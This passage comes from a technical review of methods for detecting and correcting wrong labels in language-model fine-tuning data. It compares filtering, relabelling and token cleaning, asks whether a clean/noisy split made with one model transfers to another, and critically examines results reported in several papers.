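In the same study, Nahum and colleagues compared filtering with flipping directly. They took at most 840 training examples from each of their four factual-consistency datasets and had an ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each with four prompts, judge every label. They then selected the examples where the ensemble disagreed with the label with confidence at or above a chosen threshold, and either removed them (filtering) or swapped their labels (flipping).

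They fine-tuned two models on the result: plain DeBERTa-v3 and a version already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used a quarter of the examples as validation data to choose the best checkpoint. Each score is an average over five random seeds, which also changed the split between training and validation. They used the training settings that worked best on the untouched data. As a control, they filtered or flipped the same number of randomly chosen examples.

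Filtering out flagged examples and flipping their labels both worked better as the confidence threshold rose, and at high confidence both beat training on the untouched data, by up to 4%. Flipping did better than filtering at high confidence, but worse on randomly chosen examples.

This is what the one-half rule predicts. Among all the test examples on which the ensemble and the dataset disagreed, about 46% of the labels were wrong, so flipping them all would have added errors. Among those flagged with over 95% confidence, more than two-thirds were wrong, so flipping them more than halves the number of errors. On a random sample with an error rate of 13%, flipping would leave 87% of the labels wrong. Nahum and colleagues also suggest that flipping worked better because it keeps the training set at full size, which matters when there are so few examples.

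They had also filtered or flipped the validation data, which could have affected the result. They repeated the experiment, filtering or flipping only the training data, and found no significant difference. The result may still be biased because the test labels contain errors that the ensemble shared with the annotators, and a model trained on the ensemble's flips is more likely to repeat those errors.

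### Removing and relabelling the same examples

Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compared removal with relabelling on a task with more than two classes. They corrupted up to 20% of the training labels in Snippets, a set of web search results on eight topics, and in the IMDB film reviews. Then they went through these steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the corrupted data and record the vector it produces for each text.
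2. Compare each training text with 1,000 validation texts whose labels are intact, and find its nearest neighbours.
3. Rank the training texts by how few of those neighbours have the same label.
4. Take the 20% ranked as most suspicious. Either remove them, or give each one the most common label among its neighbours if that label's share is above 80%.
5. Train BERT again and measure test accuracy.

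Besides symmetric and asymmetric noise, the experiments included concentrated noise, which changes the labels of texts that lie close together, as an attacker might. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four seeds, for two measures of similarity between vectors.

| Dataset and noise | No treatment | Cosine, removed | Cosine, relabelled | Dot product, removed | Dot product, relabelled |
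|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, symmetric | 88.64 | 89.43 | 87.85 | 86.71 | 87.32 |
| Snippets, asymmetric | 82.50 | 85.00 | 83.73 | 82.98 | 83.95 |
| Snippets, concentrated | 79.38 | 81.53 | 83.38 | 81.53 | 81.97 |
| IMDB, symmetric | 89.92 | 90.70 | 88.73 | 91.49 | 90.46 |
| IMDB, asymmetric | 89.36 | 90.78 | 90.83 | 91.58 | 90.13 |
| IMDB, concentrated | 85.98 | 87.76 | 84.73 | 87.25 | 87.46 |

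Removal and relabelling each won six of the twelve direct comparisons. Removal was the safer choice, because it beat doing nothing in eleven cases and relabelling did so in only eight. Relabelling did relatively better on Snippets and removal on IMDB. This is consistent with the detector's lower accuracy on IMDB, which was 79% with cosine similarity at 20% symmetric noise, compared with 93% on Snippets.

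Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. IMDB has two classes, so each example has only one possible wrong label, and symmetric and asymmetric noise should be equivalent. Yet relabelling with cosine similarity scored 88.73% in one IMDB row and 90.83% in the other, so differences of two points can arise by chance.

On Snippets with symmetric noise, nearly every treatment lowered accuracy. Dang and colleagues conclude that random errors can act as a useful regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. I find little support for this in the rest of the evidence. On IMDB with symmetric noise, removing flagged examples helped with all nine detectors they tried, and flipping random labels brought no lasting gain in Nahum and colleagues' controls. A simpler explanation is that removal also discarded correct examples, which hurt accuracy because the dataset had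 only about 8,000 training texts across eight classes.

### When relabelling adds errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) ranks detectors on the assumption that every error they find is eventually relabelled correctly, but notes that real relabelling can miss errors and introduce new ones.

The ranking holds if relabelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector, which is doubtful when the same neighbours are used to flag a label and to choose its replacement.

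Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, counted how many errors remain after automatic relabelling. They labelled news articles from AG News and questions from Yahoo! Answers twice, once with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, and once with automatically generated rules. Then they ran several correction methods, including their own, CANOLA. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels.

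| Dataset and labeller | Before | Docta, neighbour vote | SELC | SiDyP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| AG News, rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 16.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, rules | 78.3 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Docta gives a suspicious text the majority label of its neighbours. On AG News with the language model's labels, this raised the number of errors among the 12,000 articles by about 370. SiDyP, which also draws on neighbours, raised it by about 1,300, and the F1 score of a small classifier trained on its labels fell from 78.6 to 61.7. Nguyen and colleagues explain that neighbour-based methods can spread wrong labels. A language model tends to mislabel similar texts in the same way, so the neighbours probably outvoted many correct labels. The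 same methods helped with the rule-based labels, where errors were more common.

CANOLA first estimates a noise transition matrix from examples that look clean, then trains a model to predict the true label and passes the prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the observed label. Suppose that, according to the matrix, 30% of billing messages are labelled "refunds" and refund messages are always labelled correctly. For a message about a double charge labelled "refunds", the model predicts billing with 90% probability and refunds with 10%. Applying the matrix gives a 37% chance of observing "refunds", so the loss is 0.99 instead of 2.30, and training pushes the model less strongly towards the wrong label.

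Once the loss has settled, CANOLA blends the prediction with the old label. With a weight of 0.8 on the prediction, the double-charge example gets a new label of 72% billing and 28% refunds. The procedure then repeats, and about ten rounds were enough. Changing labels outright at every round left 17.2% of the AG News labels wrong, compared with 16.3% for blending.

### What relabelling adds to Delora

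The strongest result in favour of relabelling is an ablation in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*. The paper's method, Delora, uses two LoRAs to separate clean examples from flagged ones. It then gives each flagged text to GPT-4o, with clean examples in the prompt, and trains on the label GPT-4o returns. The table compares this with dropping the flagged texts, using test accuracy (%) on the TREC questions.

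| Noise | No noise handling | Flagged examples dropped | Flagged examples relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 95.20 | 97.41 | 98.46 |
| 40% symmetric | 90.20 | 94.29 | 97.60 |
| 20% asymmetric | 94.20 | 96.97 | 98.30 |
| 40% asymmetric | 87.40 | 91.53 | 97.40 |

Relabelling added between 1.1 and 5.9 points, with larger gains at higher noise rates, where there were more flagged texts to recover. At 40% asymmetric noise, Delora's precision and recall imply a clean subset of about 2,900 questions and a flagged subset of about 2,000. Only about 80 of the flagged questions had correct labels, so discarding the flagged subset lost very few correct labels. The gain came from GPT-4o's new labels for the roughly 2,000 mislabelled questions.

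Part of the gain therefore comes from the annotator. GPT-4o got 71% of the TREC test questions right without examples, and at that accuracy the relabelled training set would have contained about 12% errors. The clean examples in the prompt probably raised its accuracy a lot, as they did for GPT-3.5 in the NoiseAL experiments. Having GPT-4o label all the questions with the same prompt, as a control, would have shown how much the original labels still contributed.

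In the ablation at 40% noise, the clean subsets under symmetric and asymmetric noise are almost the same size, and about 99% of the labels in both are correct. Training on either subset alone should give nearly the same accuracy, but the results differ by 2.8 points, so the smaller gains in the table deserve some caution.

### Trusting new labels less

Delora uses NoiseAL's reversed cross-entropy to train on GPT-4o's labels, but not on the clean ones. With this loss, a new label can have little effect on training if the model gives it a very low probability. The drawback is that the model also learns little from a correct new label on a hard example.

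DivideMix and SelfMix treat flagged examples as unlabelled, keeping the text in training but using the model's own predictions as targets. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of this approach with discarding and relabelling. The table gives macro F1 for the same small classifier, trained on fixed BERT vectors. In the table, "Classifier" means that a simple model trained on a few correct examples produced the labels.

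| Dataset and labeller | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching (drops) | DivideMix (treats as unlabelled) | CANOLA (relabels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, language model | 19.0% | 78.6 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| AG News, classifier | 12.3% | 88.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, language model | 40.0% | 58.6 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, classifier | 47.1% | 56.8 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 56.7 |

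Relabelling came first in three of the four rows, but it led the next best method by only 0.1 to 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data beats robust training. These four rows support that only weakly, and because each method uses a different detector, they don't isolate the effect of the treatment. A classifier trained on fixed vectors also can't memorise errors as easily as a language model whose weights are all being trained.

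Performance evidently also depends on which labels a method corrects, as well as how many. On a set of medical images, Docta and CANOLA both brought the error rate down to 14.8%, but the classifier scored 87.1 on Docta's version and 82.7 on CANOLA's.

### Sending flagged examples to people

In the example at the start of this section, reviewers would read 2,400 texts instead of 10,000. If they chose the right label 95% of the time, 320 errors would remain among the 10,000 examples, a noise rate of 3.2%. Discarding the flagged examples would give a similar rate, 2.6%, but relabelling keeps all the data.

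Reaching 95% takes more care than it may seem. Nahum and colleagues had two of their own team judge 222 disputed examples independently, and the two agreed on only 75.7%. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 93.2%. Of the labels that changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one reviewer had spotted a contradiction that the other had missed.

Untrained crowd workers could not replace the experts. Nahum and colleagues paid $572 for 1,200 accepted judgements, after rejecting almost as many for missing or copied explanations. Agreement was barely better than chance, both among the workers and between their majority vote and the experts' labels. At that price, three judgements on each of 2,400 flagged texts would cost about $3,400. Running one GPT-4 prompt over all 640 test examples cost about $4.50.

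A practitioner could flip a label when the ensemble predicts a different one with more than 95% confidence. Careful readers could check the other labels that differ from the ensemble's predictions, since fewer than half of those labels were wrong.

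## Does a split made with one model suit another?

Cleaning a dataset is much cheaper if the practitioner only has to do it once. A company could find the errors in its customer messages with a small encoder model such as BERT, fine-tune a large autoregressive model on the result, and use the same data again when a better model comes out. Papers that support this kind of reuse often run three questions together:

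- Does a scoring method work on different architectures? A method may find wrong labels with both BERT and GPT-2, but not the same ones.
- Do two models flag the same examples?
- Does data cleaned with one model help another? It might even if the flags differ, because two detectors can each remove a different half of the errors.

A wrong label is wrong whichever model trains on it, so a perfect split would suit every model. But a correctly labelled example can be hard for one model and easy for another. The more of these hard examples a detector flags as mislabelled, the less reason there is to expect its split to suit another model.

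### TDRanker counts matching answers

Most scores based on training dynamics come from work on encoder models. Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*, argue that these scores don't carry over directly to autoregressive models, whose confidences are often poorly calibrated (answers given with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time). Their method, TDRanker, counts matches instead. The model trains for 20 epochs and answers every training example after each one. The score is

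correctness = (epochs in which the answer matches the observed label) / (all epochs)

TDRanker ranks the examples by this score, and a person rechecks those at the bottom. Dataset Cartography already included the same measure, although its main score was confidence.

Hanafi and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels in three public datasets and fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT on each. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a passage answers a question, the task in MELD is to decide whether a line of dialogue expresses anger or surprise, and OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of mislabelled examples in the lowest-ranked tenth.

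| Dataset and noise rate | Model | Random tenth | Ranked by variability | Ranked by mean confidence | Ranked by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, 10% | GPT-2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 34 |
| QNLI, 10% | BERT | 15 | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| MELD, 10% | GPT-2 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 42 |
| MELD, 10% | BERT | 16 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| OpenBookQA, 5% | GPT-2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| OpenBookQA, 5% | BERT | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

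On QNLI and MELD, with both models, the tenth of examples with the lowest correctness had wrong labels at two to five times the rate of a random draw. With 10% noise, that tenth has as many examples as there are errors, so the share of it that was mislabelled is also the share of all errors caught, which was less than half.

The results don't support a contrast between the two model families. On QNLI, mean confidence did worse than random selection for GPT-2 and only matched it for BERT. On MELD, it beat random selection for both models.

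The confidence baseline also differs from the one in Dataset Cartography. Hanafi and colleagues define it as the model's confidence in the answer it generates, while Swayamdipta and colleagues used the probability of the observed label. Suppose the review about cold soup has the wrong label "positive". For 17 epochs the model answers "negative" with 95% confidence, and for the last three it answers "positive" with 90%. Its mean confidence in its own answers is 0.94, which makes the review look easy. The mean probability of the observed label is only 0.18 and the correctness is 0.15, so either score would rank the review near the bottom. The result may therefore reflect this definition of confidence more than it reflects autoregressive models.

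OpenBookQA is a less favourable case. Ranking by correctness with BERT found no more errors than a random draw, although BERT answered 67% of the test questions correctly. Ranking with GPT-2 found more than twice as many errors as a random draw, although GPT-2 answered 27% correctly, about the same as guessing among four options.

In the random column, a random tenth of MELD should contain about 23 of the 231 wrong labels, but the tenth drawn for BERT contained 38, which should happen roughly once in a thousand draws. The BERT runs may have had more noise than the stated 10%, so comparing the two models' figures row by row is risky.

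Hanafi and colleagues also repeated the cleaning in rounds, correcting the lowest-ranked tenth of the examples each time, at noise rates of up to 70% and with a third model, LaMini-Cerebras-256M. The noise fell with every model, but it would have fallen even if the examples had been chosen at random, since correcting a random tenth in each of 20 rounds would remove about 88% of the errors. The more useful result is that ranking by correctness cleaned the data about twice as fast as ranking by confidence or variability.

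They then used GPT-2 to apply the method to real conversations with an AI assistant. In one set of 600 questions, labelled by whether each could be understood without the earlier conversation, a researcher found 52 faulty examples among the lowest-ranked 100 and one among the highest-ranked 100. Only 32 of the 52 had a wrong label, while the other 20 had only faulty text, such as broken grammar. They made no comparison with BERT on these data.

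### Other scores on several architectures

Li and colleagues tested their gradient method on two encoder models and a small autoregressive one. On AG News with human labelling errors, its AUC was 0.77 with RoBERTa, 0.72 with DeBERTa and 0.78 with Qwen3-1.7B. Architecture mattered more on some other datasets. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the AUC was 0.71 with RoBERTa and 0.82 with DeBERTa. On images, three architectures gave nearly equal results on one set of human labels, between 0.95 and 0.97.

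TDRanker and the gradient method both work to some extent on encoder and autoregressive models, but the model's quality and size still matter. *Donkii* (2023), an early study of error detection in instruction-tuning data, found that the choice of model size was critical. Chong and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at finding label errors in that task's data.

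### Two runs of the same model can disagree

Before comparing difficulty scores between two architectures, it helps to know how much they vary between training runs of one architecture. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained the same image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and computed several difficulty scores for every image, including the average loss and a version of the Area Under the Margin.

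Individual runs were noisy, so they averaged the scores over five runs and compared the result with the average of another five. When they split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, between 5% and 20% of the images switched halves, depending on the score. The median image's rank shifted by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. Scores generally varied more for difficult images than for easy ones, so the rankings disagree most on the examples a detector is most likely to flag. A practitioner who fine-tunes a language model once has only one run's scores, with no others to average them with.

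The scores nevertheless measured much the same thing, as a single underlying direction accounted for about 85% of the variation among them. Switching scores may therefore change the ranking less than expected, while a new seed may change it more.

Li and colleagues' results on text show how much the seed can matter. The table gives the percentage of examples their method flagged in each of five runs, after at most 40 epochs of fine-tuning.

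| Dataset | Model | Labels that are wrong | Flagged in runs 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, human errors | RoBERTa | 37.4 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| AG News, human errors | DeBERTa | 37.4 | 2.5, 3.7, 3.4, 1.1, 2.2 |
| AG News, human errors | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4 | 6.5, 5.9, 5.3, 8.1, 5.5 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | RoBERTa | 38.8 | 2.3, 46.7, 39.2, 3.6, 33.8 |
| QQP | DeBERTa | 38.8 | 4.5, 2.2, 4.2, 5.3, 2.8 |

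On QQP, RoBERTa flagged 2.3% of the examples with one seed and 46.7% with the next. At most about 5% of the examples flagged in either run could have been flagged in both. Li and colleagues explain that three of the five RoBERTa runs never fitted the wrong labels, so the errors were still easy to see in those runs.

The stage of training may therefore matter more than the architecture. After one epoch, before either encoder had memorised the errors, the method flagged 40% to 47% of the examples on QQP and the two other datasets with injected noise, close to the true error rates of about 39% to 40%. In the later AG News runs, Qwen3-1.7B and RoBERTa had almost equal AUCs, but Qwen3-1.7B flagged about seven times as many examples, so the two flagged sets can't have been similar.

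### Agreement between architectures

Kwok and colleagues also compared two families of image network, ResNet and VGG, in several widths and depths. Many images had significantly different difficulty scores under different networks, and changing the family had a larger effect than making a network deeper. For most of the scoring methods, the eight most sensitive images were enough to tell perfectly whether a set of scores came from a VGG or a ResNet. Kwok and colleagues conclude that only a minority of examples have scores that don't depend on the model. But a statistically significant difference can still be small, and the study used image networks and a dataset with few label errors.

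No comparable measurement seems to exist for flagged labels in text, but *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared which documents different models misclassified. It measured overlap as the number of documents both models got wrong, divided by the number at least one got wrong. In two of the three tasks, RoBERTa's overlap with autoregressive models was 0.24 and 0.27, while the autoregressive models overlapped with one another about 2.2 times as much. In one task, unrelated mistakes would have given an overlap of about 0.13.

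A detector's false alarms often come from examples that its model gets wrong. If models from the same family tend to get the same examples wrong, two autoregressive models would tend to raise the same false alarms, and BERT would raise different ones. That would be a reason to check flagged labels with a model from another family.

Results on preference data suggest more agreement between models. Each example in this data is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and the model learns to favour the preferred one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data. For 300 held-out examples, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably told the two responses apart. The models learned the examples in a consistent order, both across runs and across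 models.

Two models can rank examples in the same order and still need different cutoffs. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on growing shares of a dataset, adding the easiest examples first, the best share was about 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Even if the models ranked the examples identically, a filter set for the smallest model would remove 36% of the data, and nearly half of that would be useful to the largest model. This problem should be smaller for wrong labels, because they are wrong whatever the model's size.

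### The swap test

Hanafi and colleagues tested transfer by cleaning each dataset with one model's ranking and then fine-tuning the other model on it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from their ranking experiment, in which the same model trained on data with a random tenth of the labels checked and corrected.

| Dataset | Model being trained | Cleaned with the same model | Cleaned with the other model | Random tenth corrected |
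|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | GPT-2 | 79 | 79 | 73 |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 | 49 | 50 | 47 |
| MELD | GPT-2 | 76 | 75 | 72 |
| QNLI | BERT | 78 | 76 | 77 |
| OpenBookQA | BERT | 69 | 64 | 66 |
| MELD | BERT | 78 | 75 | 75 |

GPT-2 did about as well on data cleaned with BERT as on data cleaned with GPT-2. BERT lost 2 to 5 points on data cleaned with GPT-2 and did no better than after random correction. The BERT results don't support Hanafi and colleagues' conclusion that TDRanker cleans noise effectively whichever model does the ranking.

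These results don't firmly show whether a split made with one model suits another. The QNLI test set has 200 questions, so a two-point gap is four questions. The five-point gap on OpenBookQA is 25 questions out of 500. In the ranking experiment, GPT-2's lowest tenth on OpenBookQA contained 56 wrong labels and BERT's contained 26, so cleaning with GPT-2 should have left the better dataset. BERT nevertheless scored lower when trained on it. Either BERT benefits from having its own hardest errors corrected, or the differences are mostly chance. Repeating the test with several seeds would help show which.

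The random column is a better baseline than the accuracy before cleaning, because the models trained for another 20 epochs after that accuracy was measured. GPT-2's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 27% to 47% after 22 of 4,957 labels were corrected, and the extra training must explain nearly all of that gain. The column may not match the swap test exactly, though. Hanafi and colleagues describe 20 rounds of cleaning for the swap test, but most of its same-model scores are identical to those after a single round in the ranking experiment.

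The test was also forgiving, because "cleaning" meant restoring the true label, as a perfect human reviewer would, so false alarms did no harm. A practitioner who discards the flagged examples instead loses correct ones that are hard for GPT-2 but that BERT could have learned from.

### Delora with other detectors and classifiers

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* reports that Delora's detector still selected clean examples on TREC better than the competing methods when BERT replaced Llama 3.1 8B as its base model. This is evidence that the scoring method works on an encoder model, but it doesn't show whether the BERT and Llama detectors flagged the same questions.

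In the other experiment, the researchers changed the classifier that trains on Delora's output. The table shows test accuracy on TREC with 20% asymmetric noise.

| Classifier | No noise handling | SelfMix | NoiseAL | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.60 | 95.16 | 96.80 | 97.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.88 | 96.05 | 96.23 | 97.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.49 | 95.12 | 97.14 | 98.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.20 | 95.24 | 96.96 | 98.30 |

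Delora raised accuracy by 3.6 to 4.1 points with every classifier. The description suggests that the detector was the usual Llama 3.1 8B throughout. If so, the classifier that matched it gained at most half a point more than the others, or two or three of the 500 test questions.

This is good evidence that one cleaned dataset can help several models, but it comes from a single easy dataset. Delora's clean subset had 99.19% precision and 98.06% recall there, so Delora misplaced only about 110 of roughly 4,900 questions. A split that accurate should suit any classifier. 20 Newsgroups would have been a harder test, because Delora's clean subset left out many correctly labelled posts there, and their absence might have affected some classifiers more than others. GPT-4o also relabelled the flagged questions, so the classifiers learned from its answers as well as from the split.

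### Corrected labels and larger models

Labels corrected by a strong outside model may transfer better than a split, because they don't depend on what the smaller model found hard. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested corrected labels on the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. It used a frontier model to relabel SemCor, the standard training corpus, and retrained three existing systems with only the labels changed. Systems of this kind had scored between 79% and 83% for a decade. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The experiment did not test detectors, but it suggests that better labels help across architectures.

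Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference examples that a 3-billion-parameter model had ranked by difficulty. This helped somewhat, but slightly less than using the 7-billion-parameter model's own ranking. Flipping the preferences in the hardest 40% of examples did not help, so the ranking probably did not mainly identify wrong labels.

There appears to be no published test of whether a split between clean and mislabelled examples transfers to a model with more than 10 billion parameters. The largest classifier in the Delora experiments was Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers say that limited resources kept them from trying a 70-billion-parameter model. Hanafi and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise to larger models. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters, but they used preference data and were measuring difficulty. Until such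 a test is run, practitioners who clean data with a small model for a much larger one have the most reason to correct flagged labels or have people check them, because discarding them could remove examples that only the larger model can learn.

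## Wrong answers in free text and preference data

Almost all the evidence so far comes from datasets with a fixed list of labels. Much fine-tuning of large language models instead uses questions with written answers, or pairs of answers marked to show which one someone preferred. Both kinds of data contain mistakes, but most of the methods above need changes to find them.

### Why a written answer is harder to check

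Suppose a shop that accepts returns for 30 days fine-tunes a model on past replies to customers. A customer asks, "Can I still return a jacket I bought 40 days ago?", and the reply in the dataset is "Yes, you have 60 days", which is wrong. "No, the limit is 30 days" would be right, and so would a long apology that ends by offering a repair. Because the replies don't fall into a fixed set of classes, we can't use Confident Learning to count errors by class, build a noise transition matrix, or correct the reply by switching its label.

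The loss is also harder to interpret. Suppose the wrong reply has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 90% and the wrong token, "60", only 2%. The average loss per token is 0.49. A correct reply of forty tokens with unusual wording, each with a probability of 50%, has an average loss of 0.69, so small-loss selection would rank the wrong reply as cleaner. Using the total loss widens the gap (4.9 against 27.7) because the total grows with length.

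Comparing the dataset's answer with an independent one looks more promising. Two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct than it is when there are only four departments to choose from. Disagreement is weaker evidence of an error, because two correct replies can share hardly any words. Another language model usually has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

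### Agreement among several answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, built a method on such comparisons:

1. The model answers every question directly. It then answers again by reasoning step by step, criticising its reasoning and repeating the process.
2. A component called the Checker compares these two answers with the one in the dataset. Consistent examples form the clean subset, and the rest are flagged.
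3. For each flagged question, the method finds the most similar clean questions (three by default) and puts them in the prompt with their answers. The model then answers a third time.
4. A Review Agent reads this answer and the step-by-step one and writes a replacement.
5. The method keeps the half of the replacements with the lowest entropy score, adds them to the clean subset and fine-tunes with LoRA.

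The entropy score is the average of −log p over the tokens of the third answer, where p is the model's probability for each token. This is the ordinary loss per token, so it still depends on wording. The score is also calculated from the third answer, although the model trains on the reviewer's version.

Luo and colleagues call the answering models "experts" but stress that the method needs no external model. The experts therefore seem to be one model in several roles, so an error that the model makes consistently could pass every check.

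The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SelfSelect relies on the model's own ability to spot bad examples.

| Method | 30% wrong answers | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| SelfSelect | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| NoiseAL | 66.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

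When 70% of the training answers are wrong, RobustFT scores 30 points higher than plain fine-tuning, but only 2.3 points higher than the model without any fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on clean answers, so it's unclear how much improvement was possible.

Luo and colleagues conclude that language models can't identify noise effectively, because SelfSelect did worse than plain fine-tuning. On MMLU, it did worse only at 30% noise, by 0.4 points. At the two higher noise rates, it did 6 to 7 points better.

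On FPB, a test of sentiment in financial news, the RobustFT paper reports the method's accuracy at 70% noise as 76.2% in one table and 73.2% in another. The untouched model scores 75.5%, so the method either raised accuracy slightly or lowered it. The paper's percentage gains don't show which figure is correct, because the gain over the untouched model matches 76.2% and the gain over plain fine-tuning matches 73.2%.

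In the ablations on MMLU, removing the Checker or the entropy selection lowered the score by 2.5 to 3 points, to about that of the model without fine-tuning. Removing the reviewer, the retrieved examples or the step-by-step reasoning lowered it by less than a point each. Choosing which answers to trust evidently mattered more than how the replacements were written.

The tests provide little evidence about free text, even though open-ended answers are part of the paper's case for a new method. Four of the five datasets have a fixed set of answers, and the fifth, Drop, has short answers to questions about a passage, so none of the tests involves judging whether two long replies mean the same thing.

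### Ranking rewritten questions

Hanafi and colleagues tried a task with free-text answers, query rewriting, in which the model rewrites the last question of a conversation so that it makes sense by itself. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on two sets of human rewrites, with 300 and 1,100 examples, and applied TDRanker, which ranks examples by how often the model's output matches the dataset. Requiring exact matches would be too strict, so they used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each output matched the annotator's version.

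The ranking worked much worse than on yes-or-no labels, where the faulty examples clustered at the bottom. A researcher looked for mistakes in the original questions, which usually carry over into the rewrites. In a conversation about compost bins, one annotator wrote "And what conditions should maintain?", which doesn't make clear whether the conditions concern the compost or the bin. In the smaller dataset, such serious errors were only 5% more common among the lowest-ranked examples than among the highest-ranked.

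The scoring window may be part of the reason. Hanafi and colleagues counted matches only in the last ten of 20 epochs, so that examples the model learned late would still count as easy. Under the memorisation effect, a model should learn wrong answers late, so this choice probably discarded some of the most useful evidence. The judge's own mistakes would add to the problem.

### Filtering answers and replacing them

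A practitioner who can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones could have a stronger model rewrite the doubtful ones. *FiNE* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines this with filtering. Its premise is that language models give low marks to difficult questions because the answers to them are often inaccurate, so filtering on one overall score would remove the hard examples.

They had a large model give each example separate scores for how reasonable the question is, how difficult it is and how accurate the answer is. For the Chinese version of Alpaca-GPT4, an example survives if it meets any of these conditions:

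- The question scores below 7 for reasonableness, but the answer scores at least 7 for accuracy. This keeps good replies to bad questions.
- The question scores at least 8 for both reasonableness and difficulty, whatever the accuracy of the answer.
- The question scores at least 8 for reasonableness and below 7 for difficulty, and the answer scores at least 9 for accuracy.

The second condition keeps wrong answers to hard questions so that they can be repaired later. But the thresholds leave odd gaps. If the scores are whole numbers, a reasonable question with a difficulty of exactly 7 is always removed, even if its answer is perfect.

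GPT-4 then writes its own step-by-step answer to each surviving question, compares it with the original and keeps the better one. If they are equally good, it keeps the one with more lines. Finally, the method adds new questions on topics that have few left after filtering. This turned 49,000 examples into about 10,000 old ones and 5,000 new ones.

Training on the new dataset instead of the full one raised the score of Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese open model, from 4.12 to 4.85 on AlignBench, a general test in Chinese, and from 46.0% to 53.6% on HalluQA, which tests for invented facts. Three other models also improved on both tests.

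| Training data for Yi-1.5-9B | AlignBench | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|
| All 49,000 examples | 4.12 | 46.0 |
| Random subset, same size as the filtered one | 4.19 | 47.3 |
| Filtered | 4.40 | 47.1 |
| Filtered, every answer replaced | 4.47 | 50.4 |
| Filtered, better answer kept | 4.51 | 52.0 |
| Filtered, better answer kept, new examples added | 4.85 | 53.6 |

On HalluQA, filtering alone was no better than random selection, and the improvement came mostly from the replaced answers. On AlignBench, almost half of the total gain came from the new examples, which are unrelated to finding wrong answers. Keeping the better answer beat replacing every answer by only about seven of HalluQA's 450 questions.

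GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca-GPT4, and He et al. also used a version of it to grade the trained models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching that version's grading preferences more closely. They did not count how many of the original answers were wrong.

### Filtering tokens inside an answer

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) filters tokens instead of whole examples. It treats each token of an answer as having a label, "useful" or "not useful". Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss on every token, which amounts to labelling them all useful, so common phrases that the model already knows are mislabelled.

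The method scores each token by its loss under the base model minus its loss under a reference model that has had some fine-tuning. In the reply "No, the limit is 30 days", if the base model gives "30" a probability of 5% and the reference model gives it 60%, the score is ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.5. If the probability of "days" rises from 90% to 92%, its score is 0.02. The method ranks all tokens in the dataset together, keeps the top 60% and leaves the others out of the loss, so an answer made up only of low-scoring tokens contributes nothing to the loss.

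In the simpler version, the reference model is the base model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and it scores all the data once. The other version, self-evolving cleaning, splits the data into five parts and trains the reference model on all tokens of the first. For each later part, it scores the tokens with the current reference model, then trains that model further on the tokens it keeps. The last reference model is also the final model.

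The table shows the average score over seven standard tests.

| Model | All tokens | Random 60% of tokens | Fixed reference | Self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.87 | 49.43 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.70 | 56.57 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
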